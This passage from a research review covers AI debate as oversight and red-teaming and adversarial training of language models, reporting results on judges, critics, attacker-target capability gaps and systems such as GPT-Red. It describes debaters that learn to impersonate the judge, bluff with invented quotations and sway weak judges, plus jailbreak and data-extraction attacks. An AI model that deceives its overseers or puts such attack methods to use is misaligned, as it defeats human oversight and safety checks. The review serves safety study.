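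*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) studied debates between skilled people and found that in 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence. More effort from that debater would have helped, but an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which side is honest, so she can only give more resources to both.

### How strong the critic should be

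Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposes a solution, and another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree and explains why. A weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

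| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Correct verdicts where the judge checked the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

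Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairings with significant gains, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. These two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show which matters more.

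Adding rounds of rebuttal took more computation but made no measurable difference to a single verdict, which counts directly against premise 4. In the pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals could still be useful in training, though they didn't test this.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and reported plain accuracy, on which the three gains above are between 7.6 and 10.9 points. On the mathematics problems, the benefit of debate depended on what it was compared with. Debate raised the gpt-oss judge's accuracy by 5 points over consultancy, but on macro-F1 the judge did just as well when it saw the solution with no defence or criticism. Much of the gain over consultancy therefore came from avoiding the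 harm that one-sided advocacy does.

These results suggest that the overseer should make the critic as good as she can at recognising errors, and certainly better than the judge. Once the judge could see the critic's view, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so weakening the critic to match a weak proposer would have worsened the verdicts. Matching the critic evenly with its opponent doesn't help if the judge could have spotted the same errors alone.

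The drawback is that the judge tends to repeat the critic's mistakes. On one measure, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of that drop reflects harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. The critic in this design was also free to agree with the proposer, whereas a critic rewarded only for winning has a reason to use its strength against correct solutions too.

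### Training against a judge

In the Google DeepMind debates on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with that incentive. They compared this with training the generator alone against the same judge, and with training the generator on the true answers, which gives an approximate upper limit.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because an overseer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

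Mathematical accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, though both players kept competing. Kenton and colleagues tested later versions of each player against earlier ones and found no consistent improvement in either after that point. They don't know why.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded only for winning, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. It found some real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. The researchers think that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless rules, such as the word limit they used, restrict the players.

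They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the generator of misreading the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the generator reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply had made no difference, which is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' findings. Extra rounds seem worthwhile when the judge can't check claims itself.

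In one smaller experiment, using a critic that hadn't trained alongside the generator was no better than using none, so a critic has to improve along with its opponent. In another, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, and it learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. A debater can be strong at one of these skills and weak at the other. A handicap on the score doesn't distinguish between them, although the overseer wants only the ability to recognise wrong solutions.

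### Human judges and weak AI judges

Debate has helped human judges in several experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. After talking to a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who began with the right answer and then talked to an adviser arguing against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

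Carro and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with AI ones on unfamiliar scientific topics. About half of the 507 people held a false belief about the general topic at the outset. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who judged alone, while a single adviser produced no gain. The AI judges, with no beliefs planted in advance, gave mixed results:

- GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%.
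- Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.
- Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

The human result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would give 50% and every AI judge listed here was more accurate before the debate than the people were after it. The two debaters were always copies of the same model, so the differences in results came from the judges. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief beforehand, debate made the well-informed judges slightly more accurate and the misinformed ones less accurate. In the worked example's terms, t was above 1 for the first group and below 1 for the second.

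The weakest judges may do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two advisers who disagree look for the source of their disagreement, and either may change its answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time after this procedure, compared with 49.2% after a debate and 57.0% when the advisers presented their arguments independently. When one pair of advisers was tested with different judges, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for the stronger ones.

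Cooperation works by taking most of the decision away from the judge. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their answer. The procedure therefore depends on honest advisers, but debates are held because one of them might be dishonest.

### Deliberately unequal debaters

Most of these experiments used evenly matched debaters, but Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, deliberately mismatched them. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had split. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 AI judge set-ups each decided between arguments by two different models.

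Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, it won 63% of the time before one judge and more than 90% before another. By the lottery formula, the gap s was about 1.7 for the first judge and more than 9 for the second, so a handicap calculated from one judge's verdicts can be badly wrong before another.

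Each of the four models wrote half of its arguments after reading a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case, and half without it. The summary barely changed how much the judges favoured the stronger advocates, which suggests that presentation mattered more than thinking of the right points. The cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the verdicts got worse.

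*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* pitted unequal debaters against each other on questions with known answers, but it used those matches to calculate ratings and reported the judge's accuracy only for debates between copies of the same model. The worked example predicts the judge's accuracy for unequal debaters. With t at about 3, a four-to-one gap between the debaters should lower accuracy from 76% to about 68% when a coin flip assigns the sides.

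### Telling the judge which debater is stronger

The argument for telling the judge about the capability gap is that she can then discount skill. When a coin flip assigns the sides, a debater's strength is no evidence about who is right. If s = 4 and t = 2, dividing the stronger side's score by 4 in her head has the same effect as a handicap and raises her accuracy from 61% to 67%.

The judge has to get the discount on the stronger side's arguments roughly right. If she treats a four-to-one gap as sixteen-to-one, her accuracy falls back to 61%, because she now rejects good arguments from the stronger side as often as she used to accept bad ones. If she always defers to the stronger debater, she is right half the time.

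The argument against correcting for the gap is that the stronger debater may be winning because it is right. This is most likely when each side argues for its own answer, as in the experiment on cooperative advisers. In each pair, the same adviser was more accurate on all three sets of questions, and it was right in 64.6% of the disagreements. A judge who knew this and always followed the better adviser would have beaten both the average debate (49.2%) and the average cooperative discussion (62.1%). A judge who discounted that adviser's arguments because of its skill would have done worse. Whether a judge should trust the stronger debater more or less therefore depends on how the debaters got their sides, and an overseer who discloses the gap should disclose this as well.

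No judge in these experiments was told which debater was stronger. The nearest evidence, on deference among models, comes from *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), in which three models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise, with no judge. Two copies of a small Qwen model gained 7.9 points on hard mathematics problems when their partner was 9 points more accurate, and 16.9 points when it was 21.5 points more accurate. They adopted the partner's right answers about 60% of the time in both cases. When the researchers instructed the stronger partner to defend a wrong answer, the panel's result by the fourth round was 27.6 points worse than with the honest version of that partner.

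The Qwen copies deferred this much after seeing only the answers. A label saying that one side is stronger could make a judge defer even more, and judges in the Elasky experiments were already accepting the critic's claims with little scepticism.

An overseer can remove the effect of skill without telling the judge anything, by running each debate twice with the sides swapped. Suppose the stronger debater's skill multiplies its odds of winning by s = 4, and arguing for the truth multiplies a debater's odds by t = 2. The odds in favour of the truth are then 8 to 1 when the stronger debater argues for it and 1 to 2 when the weaker one does. Multiplying the two gives 4 to 1, and the square root is 2 to 1, which is t with s cancelled out. The overseer doesn't have to measure s, but she needs a judge that gives probabilities or several votes. The method takes twice as many debates and doesn't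 correct the judge's own biases. It also assumes that s is the same on both sides of a question, which Carro and colleagues (2025) found to be untrue for models arguing against their own beliefs.

An experiment on disclosure would need pairs of debaters with a measured gap, questions with known answers, and judges who can't answer them alone. Some judges would be told nothing about the debaters, some would see accurate ratings, and some would see the ratings reversed, to show how much judges defer to the rating itself. Half of the debates would assign sides by coin flip, and half would let each debater argue its own answer. The researchers should report accuracy separately for debates where the stronger side was right and where it was wrong, because a change in deference would raise one figure and lower the other, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. Detecting the predicted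 rise from 61% to 67% would take about 1,200 verdicts in each group. AI judges could easily provide that many, but it is more than twice as many people as Carro and colleagues recruited for their whole study.

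## Red-teaming and adversarial training, where the aim is to find and fix failures

Premise 4 of the contest-design argument counts both sides' effort as a gain for the overseer. In red-teaming, she wants to find failures, and only the attacker's effort produces them. Panfilov and colleagues cite studies in which attackers succeeded more often when they used more computation, and less often when the target used more for reasoning. In adversarial training, she wants the systems to learn and the defender to become hard to attack.

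Suppose the attacker is four times as strong as the defender in a lottery contest. If the overseer caps the attacker's effort to make the match even, its win rate falls from 80% to 50%, and she finds three-eighths fewer failures. If the defender is four times as strong instead, the attacker wins 20% of the time. The overseer should then strengthen the attacker, and she has no reason to stop once the match is even. She should limit the attacker only to keep the attacks realistic, as with the cap on GPT-Red's trial queries.

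### Attack success and the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues provide the most evidence on how the gap affects red-teaming. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers were open models that the researchers had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests, so that a refusal to take part wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of ability. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests, and it succeeded on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked. The researchers ran four automated attack programs on each pair and kept the best result.

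They measured the gap with MMLU-Pro scores, converting each score x to ln(x/(1 − x)) and subtracting the target's value from the attacker's. A gap of −1 could mean an attacker that scores 50% against a target that scores 73%. For the typical target, the fitted line was

**ln(success rate / failure rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.**

| Gap | Example: attacker scores 50%, target scores | Predicted attack success |
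|---|---|---|
| +2 | 12% | 94% |
| +1 | 27% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% |
| −1 | 73% | 7% |
| −2 | 88% | 1.4% |

Each unit of the gap multiplies the attacker's odds of success by about 5.6, equivalent to 300 Elo points. An attacker with the same benchmark score as its target still loses more than two times in three. At any given gap, the attacker's odds also depend on its budget, and a better attack program improves them.

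Four early Llama models departed from the common trend by resisting much stronger attackers, probably because their developer had trained them heavily for safety. Panfilov and colleagues note that some of them also refused harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the trend.

A benchmark score can badly understate how well a model could attack after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker, with 7 billion parameters, against GPT-4.1. Its success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 37% to 84.5%, a gain of nearly 400 Elo points. Attackers with only their refusals removed, as in Panfilov and colleagues' work, scored between 12% and 55% on the same test. Panfilov and colleagues expected that training a weak model into a strong attacker could break their trend, but they also noted that such attackers often did poorly against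 newer targets.

An overseer can therefore use the curve to predict how well untrained attackers will do, but not to conclude that a target is safe from every lower-scoring model.

### What a weak attacker's failure shows

A successful attack shows the overseer a failure to fix, however weak the attacker was, but an unsuccessful one may be due to the attacker's weakness as much as the target's robustness.

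A clean result from a weak red team does not rule out that an attacker as capable as the target could break it most of the time. In the bottom row of the table, the attacker is two units behind and has a true success rate of 1.4%, so it would fail on all 50 requests in about half of tests. From 50 failures, the overseer can rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 6% for that attacker. But by the fitted slope, if this attacker could break a target 6% of the time, an attacker at the target's own level would break it about 66% of the time.

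Panfilov and colleagues apply their curve to human red-teamers, whom they model as scoring 89.8% on the benchmark. The curve predicts that they would succeed 11% of the time against a target that scores 95%. This forecast assumes that people's red-teaming skill tracks their score on a test of general knowledge. Panfilov and colleagues concede that people, unlike the automated attackers they tested, use what they discover in one task on the next.

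In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6's measured safety varied widely with the attack. Every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition failed against it, though the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, using new attacks in a copy of the same scenarios, succeeded less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on sets of attacks they had held out of training, some of them chosen because they had worked well before. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set.

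A plateau in successful attacks can mislead in the same way. In ten tests where the attacker had to extract data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. An overseer who had only GPT-5.5 could easily have concluded that few weaknesses remained.

Some developers argue that a weak attacker is enough. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a testing tool in which a small local model found failures in agents built on much larger ones. Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the tool, credits this to its prepared scenarios and scoring, but accepts that subtle cases still need checking against a stronger model.

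The overseer should count distinct failures rather than successful attacks, because a hundred successes with one trick give her one thing to fix. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, an attacker that trained against an unchanging defender relied on a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while one whose defender improved alongside it used no tactic more than 30% of the time. The overseer may also do better with several different attackers than with the strongest one alone.

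### Why one-sided matches teach little

Adversarial training gives the overseer a reason to match strength that doesn't come from contest theory. Suppose a learner wins with probability p and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average, p, and strengthens or weakens what the learner did in proportion to the difference. That difference is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss. Its average square is

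**p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).**

This is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 at 99%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' training method makes this easy to see. It runs each task several times and compares the attempts within the group. When all of them earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update. With plain wins and losses and groups of eight, the share of wasted groups would be:

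| Stronger side's win rate | p(1 − p) | Groups of eight with identical results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 75% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

The researchers reduce the problem by having a judge grade each response from 0 to 1, so that one failed attack can score higher than another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their set-up to generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and which had an early version of this problem. One network, the generator, makes fake images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Early in training, the discriminator detects nearly every fake. Under the original objective, the generator's learning signal is proportional to D, the probability the discriminator assigns to a fake being real, so at D = 0.01 the generator learns almost nothing. Goodfellow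 and colleagues changed the generator's objective to make the signal proportional to 1 − D, or 0.99 here. They also set how many training steps the discriminator took for each generator step, which is a direct way to control the networks' relative strength.

The formula p(1 − p) also gives each side's effort in the lottery contest, but there it assumes that systems put in less effort when their odds are poor. The learning argument applies equally to a system that uses its full token budget in every match, because it can learn almost nothing from a 99–1 result about which of its actions were good. The argument doesn't need premise 2 or premise 3, or require the overseer to announce anything to either side.

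Both theories predict the best results near an even match, so an overseer who finds that her systems learn fastest there can't conclude that they are choosing how much effort to make. She would have to look at token use, which contest theory predicts will fall as the match becomes one-sided, but the learning argument doesn't.

The practical advice also differs because a developer can change the opponent instead of the scoring. A weaker opponent has little downside in training because she can replace it as the learner improves.

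### Choosing the opponent

Prioritised self-play turns p(1 − p) into a rule for choosing opponents. The overseer keeps a pool of saved versions of the systems, tracks how often the learner beats each one, and draws opponents with probability proportional to p(1 − p). Suppose the pool has four opponents:

| Learner's win rate | Weight p(1 − p) | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 47% |
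| 75% | 0.188 | 35% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2% |

p(1 − p) averages 0.197 per match under this rule and 0.134 if she picks opponents at random. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, used this weight for some of its agents. For others, it used a weight that kept rising as the opponent got harder.

An agent's failures can depend on the environment as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that chooses both together, looking for the pair on which the learner falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. The opponent and environment that are each hardest on average don't necessarily make the most instructive pair.

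Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, tested the effect of opponent strength by training Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on six games, including Connect Four, Liar's Dice and a simple form of poker. The model played against a random player, itself, or a search program that looked ahead by simulating between 5 and 1,000 games before each move. After 1,000 games per match-up, the researchers rated each move by how often it had led to a win, then used a method they call SCO-PAL to train the model to prefer the higher-rated moves.

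Before training, the model won 56.6% of its games against the random player, about 50% against itself, 35.2% against the weakest search program and 5.4% against the strongest. Training against itself improved the model most, raising its average win rate against four test opponents from 32% to 50% and its win rate against GPT-4 from 28% to 55%. Training against stronger or weaker opponents helped less.

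This fits the learning argument for very strong opponents, where p(1 − p) is only 0.05. It doesn't explain the random player, for which p(1 − p) is 0.246, almost the same as in self-play. Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety made the difference. The model met fewer distinct moves against very weak or very strong opponents, and duplicating the data from the weakest search program to match the amount from self-play made the results worse. A model can learn little from an opponent it beats about half the time if winning takes no skill that is useful elsewhere.

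Researchers disagree about whether the learner should face its current self or older versions. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player card game against three kinds of opponent, then tested them against rule-based players. An agent evenly matched with the other three players would win 25% of the time.

| Trained against | Wins against random play | Wins against a simple strategy | Wins against the strongest rule-based player |
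|---|---|---|---|
| Its current self | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Its past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Only the strongest rule-based player | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training only against the strongest rule-based player gave the worst result, even against that player. But each figure comes from a single training run. Self-play also had roughly four times as much experience from the same number of games, because it collected data from all four seats at the table, while the agent with a fixed opponent learned from one. The lead of current versions over past versions is small enough to be chance.

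Earlier experiments with simulated robots gave the opposite ranking. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, found that when two robots always trained against each other's latest version, one could pull ahead early and the other would never recover. Sampling opponents from older versions fixed this. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, agents trained against the latest version won 25% of their matches against agents trained in other ways, while those trained against versions sampled from the more recent half of their opponent's history won 63%. For four-legged robots, sampling from the whole history worked best.

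Patwa suggests that older opponents might help in longer training. An overseer who trains a separate attacker and defender has more reason to worry that one will pull far ahead of the other. Prioritised self-play lets her respond, because she can see this happening in the win rates.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the attacker and defender both began untrained, the defender dominated, because resisting a clumsy attack is easier than inventing a good one. They therefore trained the attacker alone first, so that it won most of the early matches and the defender had something to learn from. With this step, 22% of the attacks in the WildJailbreak collection succeeded against the defender, compared with 32% without it. The size of this difference is uncertain because results varied widely across the three runs of each version.

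They also varied the attacker's size while keeping the defender at 7 billion parameters:

| Defender | Gave way to HarmBench attacks | Gave way to WildJailbreak attacks | Answered harmless WildJailbreak requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% |
| Trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% |

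Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust, but the defender also refused more harmless requests. This suggests that an attacker somewhat stronger than the defender can train it better than an equal one can. The attackers' win rates during training weren't reported, so the results don't show which win rate is best. The attackers also settled on a narrow set of approaches, and the defenders did worse against kinds of attack they hadn't seen, a weakness that a closer match in capability wouldn't have fixed.

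In each round of Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets*, one model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender. A separate classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. Training a 14-billion-parameter model this way cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 74% to 37%. Training the same model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks, cut it to 51%. The defender-only model quickly became almost perfect against the attacks it trained on, which left it little more to learn from them. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer for the same number of steps.

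The paper also proves that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every possible request. Refusing always earns the defender at least zero, so if some request led it to an answer that scored below zero, the attacker would send that request and the defender would do better by refusing. The guarantee does not involve effort, but it depends on the accuracy of the classifier that defines "safe" and assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which Guan and Hou's debaters did not reach.

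As in the Google DeepMind debates, sharing weights didn't keep the two roles evenly matched. The defender in Self-RedTeam started behind and ended up winning most rounds. The overseer wants this, but p(1 − p) shrinks as training succeeds, so she needs a stronger attacker to keep the defender improving.

OpenAI built its attacker, GPT-Red, from its best available model, GPT-5.5, and gave it about as much reinforcement learning as the company's recent production models received. In smaller controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that followed a prompt, the same model able to test its attacks first, and one that learned during self-play. The learning attacker produced the most robust defenders. Its later versions beat nearly every earlier version of the defender more often than its earlier versions had, so it was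 improving in general and not only adapting to its latest opponent.

With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against several, especially defenders that were robust in different ways. In one test they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks it had found for each on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to target weaknesses specific to each defender. The variety of opponents mattered, as the variety of moves did in Zhang and colleagues' games, and a win rate doesn't measure either.

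OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. On one hard class of attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the gain. For certain attacks, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 only on the less successful half and kept the more successful half for testing, so the model had to generalise to stronger attacks to do well.

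### Telling the attacker which target it faces

In red-teaming, an overseer has to decide whether to tell the attacker which system it is attacking. This matters only if different targets have different weaknesses. Suppose an attacker knows nine attacks, each of which works on exactly one of nine defenders. If it knows which defender it faces, it always succeeds. If it doesn't, and can submit one attack without testing, it succeeds 11% of the time. With three trial queries before submitting, it succeeds 44% of the time, and with eight it always succeeds. Disclosing the defender's name saves the attacker these queries, so an overseer who allows plenty of them gains little by withholding the name.

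GPT-Red is close to this case. According to Wallace and colleagues, it typically receives the user's latest message, the text it may replace and the results of its queries, which sometimes include the probabilities that the defender gave to each word. Their account doesn't mention a name or rating for the defender. Many attacks fail to carry over between defenders, which suggests that a name would help, though only if the attacker had trained against that defender. A name would have helped Bullwinkel and colleagues' largest attacker much less, because after training against GPT-4.1 it succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time against three smaller models it had never trained against.

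How much the overseer tells the attacker should depend on her aim. If she is testing a product before release, she should share whatever a real attacker could find out, and usually more, because withholding information makes the target look safer than it is. An outsider might know a product well without knowing which model runs it. GPT-Red was in this position when it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the business and a simulation to practise on, and it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. If the overseer is training an attacker for use on future models, withholding the target model's name makes more sense, since the attacker then has to learn how to probe a system it doesn't recognise.

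Telling the attacker how strong the target is could make it give up, a worry that comes from contest theory. None of these experiments tested this. The overseer can easily guard against it by requiring the attacker to use all its trial queries. She could test for it by giving the same attacker accurate, inflated or no ratings of the same target and counting the queries it chooses to make.

A defender that is told a request is an attack can simply refuse, and its behaviour is then weak evidence of how it treats ordinary users. Self-RedTeam prevents the defender from working out which requests are attacks. Half of the requests given to the attacker are harmless, and the attacker rewrites them to look suspicious, so a defender that refuses everything loses half of its rounds for refusing harmless requests. Each role also keeps its reasoning private. Two Llama models refused far more harmless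 requests with no reasoning than with private reasoning. The researchers didn't test reasoning that the opponent could read, so the experiment supports letting the systems reason but doesn't show whether hiding their reasoning helps.
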